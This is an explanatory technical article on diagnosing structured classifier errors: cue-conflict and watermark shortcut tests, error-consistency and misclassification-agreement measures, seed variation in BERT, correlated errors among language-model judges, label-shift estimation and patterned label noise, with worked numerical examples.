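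| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The paper concludes that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias, and that modern training reduces this dependence. Losing local shape does hurt the basic ResNet-50's performance far more than losing texture. However, the two treatments differ in strength. By the paper's measurements, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger filter might have hurt performance more. The shuffle also creates new edges between the pieces,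 which could themselves cause errors.

Comparisons down a column are safer because the alteration is the same throughout. When the filter reduced texture, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost about 2%. By this test too, the network depends on texture much more than people do.

The two experiments also measure different things. A network might follow texture whenever texture and shape disagree, yet do well without texture because shape is enough. It would then show a strong texture preference in the conflict test but only a modest loss of accuracy when texture is suppressed.

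Kim and colleagues accept much of the criticism but still want to measure preference. They made 6,000 new images in 20 classes, half with a distinctive shape and half with a distinctive texture, and scored a model by how high it ranked the correct label among all its labels. On these images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the original test. People also agreed much more about what the new images showed. But a set chosen to present each cue clearly and separately measures how well a model can use each cue, which does not necessarily determine which one prevails in an image that contains both.

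*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested networks on a new set of conflict images. Standard networks mostly followed texture, while networks that also used language in training relied more on shape.

### Conflicts in vision-language models

Vision-language models accept both pictures and text, and many combine an image network such as CLIP with a language model. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) asked a range of these models multiple-choice questions about the original shape-texture images. Of the answers that matched either shape or texture, between 52.9% and 73.8% matched shape, well above the ResNet-50 but well below people. On average, 79% of all answers matched one of the two cues, so the ratio leaves out far fewer answers than it does for the older networks. Changing the instructions could move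 the shape share to between 49% and 72%.

A follow-up, *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026), covers seven other conflicts, using images that combine different objects. For example, the left half of an image shows one object and the right half another, or a word is written over an object it doesn't name. The table gives, for each pair of cues, the share of answers that followed the first cue, counting only answers that matched either cue.

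| Conflict | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object or written word | 67.5% | 93.4% | 56.7% | 88.0% |
| Coarse pattern or fine detail | 79.5% | 44.1% | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| Foreground or background | 59.5% | 51.9% | 54.4% | 52.9% |
| Left or right | 51.2% | 72.2% | 47.2% | 53.3% |

The models have no common profile, and a finding about one is weak evidence about another. Model size had a consistent effect only on the conflict between object and word. In the Qwen3.5 family, the smallest model followed the object in 29.4% of its matching answers and the 27-billion-parameter model in 96.5%.

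Prompts that named a cue could direct the models almost perfectly to a side of the picture or to the written word, but they failed for some other cues, including amplitude. An image's amplitude spectrum records how strong each of its wave patterns is, and its phase spectrum records where the waves lie. Prompting the models to go by amplitude raised the share of answers that did so only from 0.3% to 2.2%. Unmatched answers, which named neither object, rose from 4.1% to 28.6%, so the prompts mostly made the models worse at recognising anything.

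Some conflict tests use pictures that contradict prior knowledge. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models from that year on such pictures, including a version of the Ebbinghaus illusion in which the two circles really do differ in size. The models averaged 17% accuracy. Writing the name of the illusion or other subject on the picture lowered the average to 13%, which suggests that recognising the subject was part of the problem. Asking the models to rely only on the image, or to check their answers, raised accuracy by less than 3 points.

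### A watermark that means "carton"

Most items in these tests were artificial from the start. ImageNet-W instead starts with the 50,000 ordinary photographs in ImageNet's validation set. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues noticed that many training pictures of cartons carry a semi-transparent watermark in Chinese characters, probably because they came from carton factories' websites. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. The researchers put a similar watermark on every validation picture and compared each model's predictions before and after.

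The watermark now matches the correct label for cartons but not for the other 999 classes, so a model that has learned the shortcut should get better at cartons and worse at everything else. A ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose from 48% to 88%, while its overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. If the watermark had only made the pictures harder to see, accuracy on cartons would not have improved.

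The carton column gives a better estimate of the shortcut's effect than the fall in accuracy, which would overstate it several times over. The average probability of "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%, while accuracy fell by 26.7 points. Most of the new errors therefore probably went to other labels, perhaps because the characters covered part of the object or looked unfamiliar.

Models trained on more data had a milder form of the problem. Three versions of CLIP lost 4 to 5 points of overall accuracy and gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. Their average probability of "carton" rose by at most 0.03 points, so the watermark seems to affect them mainly when the picture already looks like a carton. The validation set has only 50 carton pictures, so 12 points is six pictures, but every model in the comparison changed in the same direction. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION,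 the large public dataset that two of the three CLIP versions were trained on.

### Two shortcuts at once

Li and colleagues also built UrbanCars, in which a model has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. A second object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matches in 95%. The two shortcuts are independent, so both match in 90.25% of the pictures and neither matches in 0.25%. The test set contains all the combinations equally often, and the analyst measures how far accuracy falls when the background doesn't match, when the object doesn't match, and when neither does.

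They found that many methods for reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on the other. Their ImageNet results include a possible example, a ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures to reduce reliance on texture. It gained 52 points on cartons from the watermark, compared with 40 for the ordinary ResNet-50. But its average probability of "carton" rose by 4.9 points, compared with 7.6 for the ordinary model, so whether its reliance on the watermark had increased depends on the measure.

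A larger fall in accuracy need not mean that a model relies more on the remaining shortcut. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows why in a simple linear model where the true feature and the shortcuts each contribute a fixed amount to the score. The margin for an item is

M = s_c + (sum of s_j for shortcuts that agree with the label) − (sum of s_j for shortcuts that disagree)

Here s_c is the strength of the true feature and s_j is the strength of shortcut j. The model is right if M is above zero. Suppose the true feature has strength 2, the background 3 and the object 1.5, and further training removes the object's influence.

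| Background | Object | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | 6.5 | 5 |
| Agrees | Disagrees | 3.5 | 5 |
| Disagrees | Agrees | 0.5 | −1 |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | −2.5 | −1 |

The background's strength is still 3, although it seems more important because the model now fails whenever the background misleads, even beside a helpful object. These failures occur because the object no longer happens to offset the background. The lowest margin has improved from −2.5 to −1, and Alavi proves that in this model, accuracy in the worst group never falls when training neutralises another shortcut.

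Deep networks are more complex than this example, but Alavi's experiments with them showed the same signs. An analyst can check whether reliance on the background has changed by editing the background and measuring how far the score moves. In the example, it moves by 6 both before and after the training, regardless of how accuracy changes.

### What an edit can establish

The earlier comparisons of chest scans by hospital did not show which of several differences a network had used. Editing the images avoids this problem because the experimenter decides which ones get the cue. If adding a watermark to a photograph changes the prediction, the edit caused the change. The experimenter needs further evidence to show that the model responded to the watermark as a cue, rather than to the disturbance of the picture, and that the result extends to other kinds of pictures.

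Predictions that move towards the label associated with the cue are more informative than predictions that scatter, so in ImageNet-W, how often a model predicts "carton" is a better guide than its accuracy. Alavi recommends comparing each edit with a placebo, which uses the same operation but should not matter. To test whether water makes a model predict "waterbird", one would paste the bird onto a lake and also onto a second land scene. If both changes affect the score equally, the model is probably reacting to the pasting.

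Automatic editing tools can also alter the object by mistake, in which case a changed prediction may be correct. Alavi therefore has people check a sample of the edits. If predictions change after a share c of the edits, and a share d of the edits spoiled the object, then the rate of change among the sound edits lies between

(c − d) / (1 − d) and c / (1 − d)

with zero as the lowest possible value. With c = 12% and d = 20%, the range runs from 0 to 15%, so the spoiled edits could account for every change. If the tool spoils only 2% of the edits, the range narrows to 10–12%, and most of the changes must come from edits that left the object intact.

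## Whether other models, training runs and people make the same errors

The tests in the last section work only once someone suspects a particular cue. Without a suspected cue, researchers can still check whether other models, other training runs or people make the same errors. Suppose a model labels a picture of a bear "chair" in a test with 16 classes. If errors were random, another model that also misclassified the bear would answer "chair" about one time in 15. When separate systems keep giving the same wrong answers to the same pictures, their errors are unlikely to be random.

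### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to measure whether two classifiers fail on the same items. It uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. Two accurate classifiers agree on most items simply because both are usually right, so the measure has to allow for that. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, both are right on a share p₁p₂ of the items and both are wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The agreement to expect by chance is therefore

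c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

With c_obs for the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Cohen's kappa can also compare two classifiers' records of right and wrong answers. It is 0 when their errors overlap as much as chance predicts, 1 when both fail on exactly the same items, and negative when their errors overlap less than chance predicts.

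For example, two models with 60% accuracy each would agree by chance on 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the items. If they actually agree on 76%, kappa is 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5. The table shows the counts for 100 items, with the counts expected by chance in brackets.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 48 (36) | 12 (24) |
| Model A wrong | 12 (24) | 28 (16) |

When model A is wrong, model B is also wrong 70% of the time, compared with 40% if the errors were unrelated.

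*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa, for two classifiers with the same accuracy, as the share of items on which one would have to copy the other, assuming that it answers independently on the rest. In the example, kappa is 0.5, so one classifier would copy the other on 50 of the 100 items. They would agree on those 50 and, by chance, on 52% of the other 50, which is 26, for a total of 76 agreements.

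Kappa is harder to interpret when the accuracies differ. A model that is right on 90% of the items and one that is right on 50% must disagree on at least 40%, so their kappa cannot exceed 0.2. If one model makes no errors, kappa is 0 whichever errors the other makes.

### Networks compared with people

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared people with sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, using ordinary photographs, silhouettes, line drawings and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. On all three kinds of altered image, the errors of two networks overlapped more than the errors of two people did. On cue-conflict images and line drawings, the networks' errors overlapped with people's barely more than expected by chance.

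They also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its developers designed to resemble the primate visual system. The table gives average error consistency on the cue-conflict images.

| Pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

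CORnet-S made almost the same errors as an ordinary ResNet-50, and its errors were no closer to people's than those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Network architecture generally mattered little. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 were the most similar pair in the study, with a kappa of 0.793, though they differ in depth by more than a hundred layers. All these networks learned from the same photographs, so their agreement may come from the data as much as from how they process images.

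The low kappa values between people and networks on cue-conflict images partly reflect the networks' texture bias. If shape counts as the correct answer, people are right much more often than networks that follow texture. This gap in accuracy limits kappa, which can't exceed 0.12 for accuracies of 80% and 20%. Silhouettes allow a fairer comparison because people averaged 75% and networks 54%, so kappa could be as high as 0.56. On silhouettes, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did make errors more like those of people.

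### Newer networks and the uncertainty of kappa

A larger comparison in 2021 tested 52 networks on 17 kinds of image manipulation, but reported error consistency without confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues added them by bootstrapping, which means drawing items at random from the original data, with replacement, and recalculating the result thousands of times. People still agreed with each other more than with the networks, so the main finding held. The network closest to people was a vision transformer trained with CLIP's method on captioned pictures.

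The differences between networks were much less certain. Each network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, but the broad order was fairly stable, and about 94% of pairs kept their order when the data were resampled. On Brain-Score, a leaderboard that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, any of the top ten could have been second in error consistency.

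A single kappa estimated from 400 items has a 95% interval about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks in the 2021 study. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 items per classifier and an accuracy of around 75%. Above 90% accuracy, there are too few errors to compare, and kappa estimates from small samples tend to be too low.

### Which wrong label each system gives

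Two models that fail on the same 40 pictures have an error consistency of 1 even if they never give the same wrong label. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, proposed two measures that take the label into account.

Misclassification agreement uses only the items that both systems get wrong. The analyst tabulates one system's wrong labels against the other's and calculates Cohen's kappa for that table. In the example above, both models were wrong on 28 items. Suppose they gave the same wrong label on 14 and each model used all 16 labels equally often. The agreement expected by chance is 1/16, so misclassification agreement is (0.5 − 0.0625) / (1 − 0.0625) = 0.47.

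The correction accounts for how often each system uses each label, so two networks that call almost everything "bottle" do not score highly just because they agree. It does not account for the true class, which matters when there are few classes. Neither system can give the true label on an item that both get wrong, so two systems that pick a wrong label at random agree more often than the correction assumes. With K balanced classes, their expected score is 1/(K − 1)² instead of 0. This is 0.004 for 16 classes, 0.11 for four, and 1 for two, where only one wrong label is possible.

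Two systems can give the same wrong labels just because they confuse the same pairs of classes. A permutation test accounts for this if it shuffles one system's wrong labels only among items that share a true class and that both systems got wrong. A significant result is then evidence that the systems agree about individual items more than their shared class confusions would predict.

Class-level error similarity needs only the two confusion matrices. The analyst removes the correct answers, adds 0.5 to every cell to avoid zeros, and converts each row to proportions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence then measures the difference between the two systems' rows for each class. It is 0 if the rows are identical and 1 bit if they have no label in common. If one system calls 80% of its misclassified cats dogs and 20% foxes, and the other does the reverse, the divergence is 0.28 bits before the adjustment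 for zeros. The total distance D is the sum of these values, each multiplied by the number of errors in the class, and the similarity is 1 / (1 + D).

This measure works for old results whose individual answers no longer exist and for systems tested on different images, but it cannot show whether two systems fail on the same images. The published formula uses raw counts as weights, so D grows with the number of errors, and scores are comparable only between tests of similar size.

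Xu and colleagues applied all three measures to the 2021 data. Some pairs had high error consistency but low misclassification agreement, meaning that they tended to fail on the same images but often gave different wrong labels. This happened mostly on badly degraded images, where both systems had low accuracy. Other pairs, usually with high accuracy, had few errors in common but tended to give the same wrong label on the images they both got wrong.

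### A scale of human difficulty

Settings such as the width of a blur or the contrast of an image have no common unit, so a comparison at "level 3" of two distortions may set an easy task beside a nearly impossible one. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put the distortions from the 2021 data on a common scale by measuring how far each one lowered human accuracy:

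Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u

Here l_d and l_u are people's average accuracy, in log-odds, on distorted and undistorted images, and s_u is the standard deviation of the undistorted results. A clustering method then divided the conditions into four groups. In the hardest group, people performed at chance and hardly agreed in their errors, so a network's failure to match them there would be uninformative.

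The study scored each network by averaging its error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then dividing by the same average for pairs of people. No model was as close to people as people were to each other. Under moderate distortion, vision-language models and convolutional networks resembled people more than vision transformers did, but under severe distortion, convolutional networks resembled people less than the other two did. The paper's introduction reverses the order of transformers and convolutional networks, but its abstract agrees with its results.

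The ranking is weak evidence about architecture itself. The transformer group includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network, and the groups also differ in their training. Vision transformers often had high accuracy on the moderately distorted images, and a model that makes fewer errors than people cannot match them closely on error consistency. However, the change of order shows that averaging over all levels of a distortion can hide which networks fail like people.

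Which errors people made depended more on difficulty than on the type of distortion. Their confusion matrices tended to be more alike for two different distortions of similar difficulty than for mild and severe versions of the same one. An analyst comparing a model's confusions under blur and noise should therefore match the difficulty before attributing the difference to the type of distortion.

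### Training runs that differ only in the random seed

Training a network involves random choices, such as the starting values of some weights and the order of the examples. Software generates these from a number called the seed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT on the MNLI sentence pairs, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

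The 100 runs behaved very similarly on new MNLI sentence pairs. Their accuracies ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average, which implies an error consistency of at least 0.74. All the runs got the same 526 of 9,815 pairs wrong, which would practically never happen if their errors were unrelated.

The runs differed greatly on HANS, where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. The table gives accuracy on some of the pairs whose correct answer is "non-entailment".

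| Construction | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The earlier HANS experiment used a single BERT, which got none of the swapped sentences right. That run relied on overlap, but another run of the same procedure could have classified most of the swaps correctly. The failure on passives recurred in all 100 runs, so it is much better evidence about what BERT tends to learn from MNLI.

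A consistent rule in one model's errors supports a conclusion about that model, but a conclusion about its architecture or training data requires repeated runs. Low agreement between runs is not evidence that either fails at random, because each may be following a different stable rule. If one run follows word overlap and another follows grammar, for example, their errors on HANS will have little in common. An analyst should inspect a separate confusion matrix for each run, because adding the matrices together would make two different rules look like one inconsistent model.

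Later work suggests that the runs fall into groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group that used grammatical information fairly successfully and another that treated sentences roughly as unordered collections of words. It cites Juneja and colleagues, who found that the two groups' weights lie in separate basins, which are regions of low training loss with higher loss between them.

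Some variation between runs is only noise from the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller model, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the paper estimates that this would fall to 0.21 points on an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the estimated fall was only from 2.24 points to 2.08, so most of the variation was real. Test-set noise cannot explain the variation on swapped sentences, where the standard deviation was 17 points, because with 1,000 sentence pairs it would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points.

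### Correlated errors among language models

Models from different developers also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly.

| Data | Models | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
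| Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Agreement was higher among models from the same company or with the same basic architecture, and also among more accurate models, even from different companies. The random baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. If a question had one plausible wrong option and two absurd ones, models would often agree on the wrong answer even if they had little else in common.

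*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested legal knowledge and found that models that failed on the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended error consistency to include which label each model chooses and how confident it is. Their measure, CAPA, calculates observed agreement as the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its output probabilities. If one model gives two options 51% and 49% and another gives them 49% and 51%, their observed agreement is about 50%, whereas comparing only their top answers would count a complete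 disagreement. Across 130 language models, similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers.

Shared errors weaken any system that uses several models to check an answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 MNLI sentence pairs to nine language models from seven families. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. A standard formula converts the average correlation r between the models' errors into a number of independent votes:

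n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With nine models (k = 9) and an error correlation of r = 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Wrong "contradiction" answers made up 51% of the confusions on those pairs, although "contradiction" was the correct answer for only 16.5% of the full set. The models therefore tended to give the same wrong label, which a pooled confusion matrix would show as a column with too many entries.

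Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose three models are each wrong half of the time, and knowing whether one is wrong reveals nothing about any other. All three would be wrong together on a quarter of the items if the number of wrong models were always odd, but never if it were always even. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. Because there were few problems, the 5.2% figure has a wide uncertainty range, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

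Question format also affects how often all models fail on the same question. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models failed on 12.7% of them, a far higher share than with multiple choice. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests can hide questions that no model can answer.

Choosing models from different families does not help as much as one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

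p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

With both error rates at 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces shared errors more, to 6.8%. In tests with probes on 15 models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

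### Hard and mislabelled items

Two systems that share a strategy make similar errors, but so can two systems with different strategies. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different steps but always produce the same output. In practice, systems with different strategies more often make similar errors because some test items are hard for everyone or have the wrong label.

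A few wrong labels can create high error consistency between two models even if their errors on the correctly labelled items are completely unrelated. For example, if 3% of the labels are wrong and neither model gives the false answers that the test counts as correct, both are marked wrong on all of those items.

| Accuracy on correctly labelled items | Measured accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
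| 70% | 67.9% | 0.07 |
| 90% | 87.3% | 0.21 |
| 97% | 94.1% | 0.49 |

When some test labels are wrong, error consistency can rise steeply with accuracy even if the models share no strategy, because mislabelled questions make up more of their recorded errors as their real errors become rarer. This could account for part of the finding that more accurate language models make more similar errors. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which counts against difficulty as the main cause. Their result does not rule out mislabelling, because a mislabelled question can be easy.

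Difficulty also explained little of the overlap in errors among Kohli's nine judges. Simulated judges that erred independently, but more often on sentence pairs that people disagreed about, did far better as a panel than the real ones. Difficulty accounted for 7% to 14% of the real panel's shortfall on MNLI, depending on how finely Kohli divided the pairs. But this measure of difficulty is based on disagreement among people, and a pair that people find easy may be hard for every language model.

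The 526 sentence pairs that all 100 BERT runs got wrong are of several kinds. In one pair, the second sentence adds "said the report" to a fact from the first, which mentions no report, but its label is still entailment. Others require counting or knowing how long a forearm is. Some have high word overlap but no entailment, and these do fit the suspected shortcut.

Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, found a similar mixture in small photographs. They trained networks with different seeds on CIFAR-10, averaged their output probabilities for each test image, and measured disagreement by the entropy of the average. When the networks confidently agreed on a wrong class, the image was often mislabelled or had a background typical of that class, such as a plane above the sea that they classified as a ship.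 When they disagreed, the image often lacked the usual features of its class or had a feature common to several classes, such as a white background.

Most of the extra errors on three newer test sets came from images on which the networks disagreed. The shared errors are the best place to look for a shortcut, but here they would explain only a small part of the fall in accuracy. People should first check the labels of the items that every run gets wrong. If a picture of a plane above the sea is correctly labelled and every run still gets it wrong, the analyst can test for a shortcut directly by moving the same plane to a different background.

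## Other causes of structured errors

A pattern in a confusion matrix can have causes other than a shortcut, including naturally similar classes, small samples, a change in class frequencies, mistakes in the labels, hidden subgroups and a loss of information in the input. An analyst can check for each of these.

### Changed class frequencies

Suppose a two-class classifier correctly labels 90% of class 1 items and 80% of class 2 items. The table shows how its results change when class 1 grows from 50% to 90% of the test items.

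| | Balanced classes | 90% class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 items called 2 (share of all items) | 5% | 9% |
| Class 2 items called 1 (share of all items) | 10% | 2% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 89% |
| Wrong answers among "class 2" predictions | 11% | 53% |
| Prediction entropy | 0.99 bits | 0.66 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.40 bits | 0.16 bits |

The classifier is the same in both columns, but the more common error has changed direction, and with 1,000 items Bowker's test would find a significant asymmetry both times. The lower prediction entropy looks like the start of a pile-up, and the lower mutual information looks like a loss of ability. Normalising the rows removes the effect, so an analyst can compare entropy or mutual information across the two test sets by calculating both from the normalised rows, with every class weighted equally.

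*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) applied one detector to three collections of data and measured its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct. Precision was 100% on a collection where every item was a true case and 91% on one where 82% were. It fell to 18.3% on the third, because only 10.5% of the items there were true cases. The average of the first two precisions, 95.5%, would have been a very poor prediction for the third. A calculation from the detector's error rates and the share of true cases in the third collection gave 17.7%.

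### Estimating class frequencies without labels

If only the class frequencies have changed, an analyst can estimate the new ones from the model's predictions alone. Let x be the share of class 1 in the new data. The classifier above will then call a share 0.9x + 0.2(1 − x) of the items "1". If it calls 83% of them "1", solving the equation gives x = (0.83 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.9. With more classes, there is one such equation for each label:

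q_j = Σ_i p_i R_ij

Here q_j is the share of new items that the model labels j, p_i is the unknown share of class i, and R is the row-normalised matrix from the original data. Solving for the p_i means inverting R.

Epidemiologists have corrected screening results this way since at least 1966. In *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, Moreo (2025) traces a machine-learning version of the correction to 2008 and its rediscovery to *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018).

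Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, already called the inversion a standard procedure and proposed an alternative that uses the model's output probabilities. The alternative takes the class frequencies in the training data as its first estimate of those in the new data. For each new item, it multiplies the model's probability for each class by the ratio of that class's estimated frequency to its training frequency, then rescales the results to add up to one. The average of these probabilities over all new items becomes the next estimate, and the steps repeat until the estimate settles. The table gives average results over ten runs on artificial data, with a network trained on balanced classes.

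| True share of class 1 | Repeated updating | Matrix inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

Inversion probably did worse partly because Saerens and colleagues measured the confusion matrix on the training data, where a network tends to be more accurate than on new data. Rates that are too favourable pull the estimates towards the middle. In the example above, using 0.95 and 0.1 instead of 0.9 and 0.2 would lower the estimate from 90% to 86%. Lipton and colleagues avoid this by measuring the matrix on labelled data held out from training.

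Both approaches remain in use. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) calls them the two leading ways to estimate label shift without retraining the model. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) adds a test for confirming a particular suspected shift, but still recommends methods such as Lipton and colleagues' for estimating one.

### What the estimate assumes

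Lipton and colleagues assume that the inputs within each class are distributed as before, that every class in the new data also occurs in the original data, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. Matrices A and B are not invertible because each has identical rows, so any class frequencies would lead to the same predictions. Matrix C is invertible, so although a model that follows its rule is wrong about three-quarters of the items, its predictions would be enough to calculate the class frequencies exactly.

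Even when the assumptions hold, the estimate can be very uncertain. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026), 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study tested positive for HIV, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's error rates lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the false alarm rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

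The first assumption is the most likely to fail. Sometimes the failure is obvious. With its original error rates, the classifier in the example would call between 20% and 90% of items "1", whatever the class frequencies. If it calls 95% of a large sample "1", the formula estimates that class 1 makes up 107% of the data, so the error rates must have changed. But the formula can also give a wrong answer that looks reasonable. Suppose the classes are still balanced, and the classifier now calls 76% of class 2 items "1" instead of 20%. It then calls 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 83% of all items "1", and the formula again estimates that class 1 makes up 90% of the data.

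A small labelled sample would be enough to rule out pure label shift, in which only the class frequencies change. Among 50 items of class 2, the classifier would call about 38 "1", compared with about 10 under pure label shift, which leaves the normalised rows of the confusion matrix unchanged. Unchanged rows would not prove pure label shift, because the inputs may have changed in ways that don't affect the classifier's answers.

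Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, tested a case where the assumption probably fails, with driving images from Singapore as the original data and images from Boston as the new data. Their method gives each image a set of possible labels that should contain the correct one at least 90% of the time. The sets did so less than 90% of the time, even with the true class frequencies for Boston. Allowing for uncertainty in the frequencies raised the rate above 90%, but Li and colleagues warn that this margin shrinks as the sample grows.

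### Patterned mistakes in the training labels

A model can also learn a pattern of errors from the people or software that labelled its training data. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, tested this on the ten classes of photographs in CIFAR-10. They generated a random confusion matrix in which each class kept its correct label 50% of the time, received one wrong label 30% of the time, and received another 20% of the time. They changed the training labels to match this matrix and trained a network until it fitted all of them, including the wrong ones. The network's confusion matrix on new images was close to the one they had generated, with large counts in the same cells.

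In another experiment, they relabelled 30% of the cats as objects, then trained a network to sort the photographs into animals and objects. Only 3% of all the training labels were wrong. On new images, the network classified roughly 30% of cats as objects and classified other animals largely as before, although the training labels did not identify which photographs showed cats.

Nakkiran and Bansal also varied the share of one class that they relabelled as another. The network's error rate rose roughly in step with the share of wrong labels, whereas an ideal classifier would predict the correct class until the wrong labels outnumbered the correct ones, and then always predict the wrong class. They suspect that such networks behave somewhat like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training item. If 30% of the training cats were labelled "object", a nearest-neighbour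 classifier would give about 30% of new cats that label.

The effect did not appear when training stopped before the network had fitted the wrong labels. It also did not appear with a simpler kind of network that could not tell cats from dogs well enough to treat cats separately.

Patterned label noise could produce matrices like several of those discussed earlier. *Conveyance* (2026), a paper on learning from imperfect labels, adds one kind of noise that moves 60% of each class's labels to "cat" and "dog", and another that moves 45% of the labels in one direction between similar classes, such as from cat to dog. If a network reproduced the first kind, the cat and dog columns of its matrix would be overfull. If it reproduced the second, a few cells would be large without matching large cells across the diagonal.

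An analyst can check for this cause in three ways:

- Test the model on carefully labelled items from the original source. Errors copied from the training labels should already be present before any shift.
- Have people recheck a sample of the training labels for the classes the model confuses.
- Correct those labels and retrain, or stop training earlier, and see whether the pattern fades.

If nobody can recheck the labels, *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) offers a way to estimate the pattern of labeling mistakes from the noisy data alone. The method assumes that mistakes depend only on the true class, and that an item is more likely to receive a class's label if it belongs to that class than if it belongs to any other.

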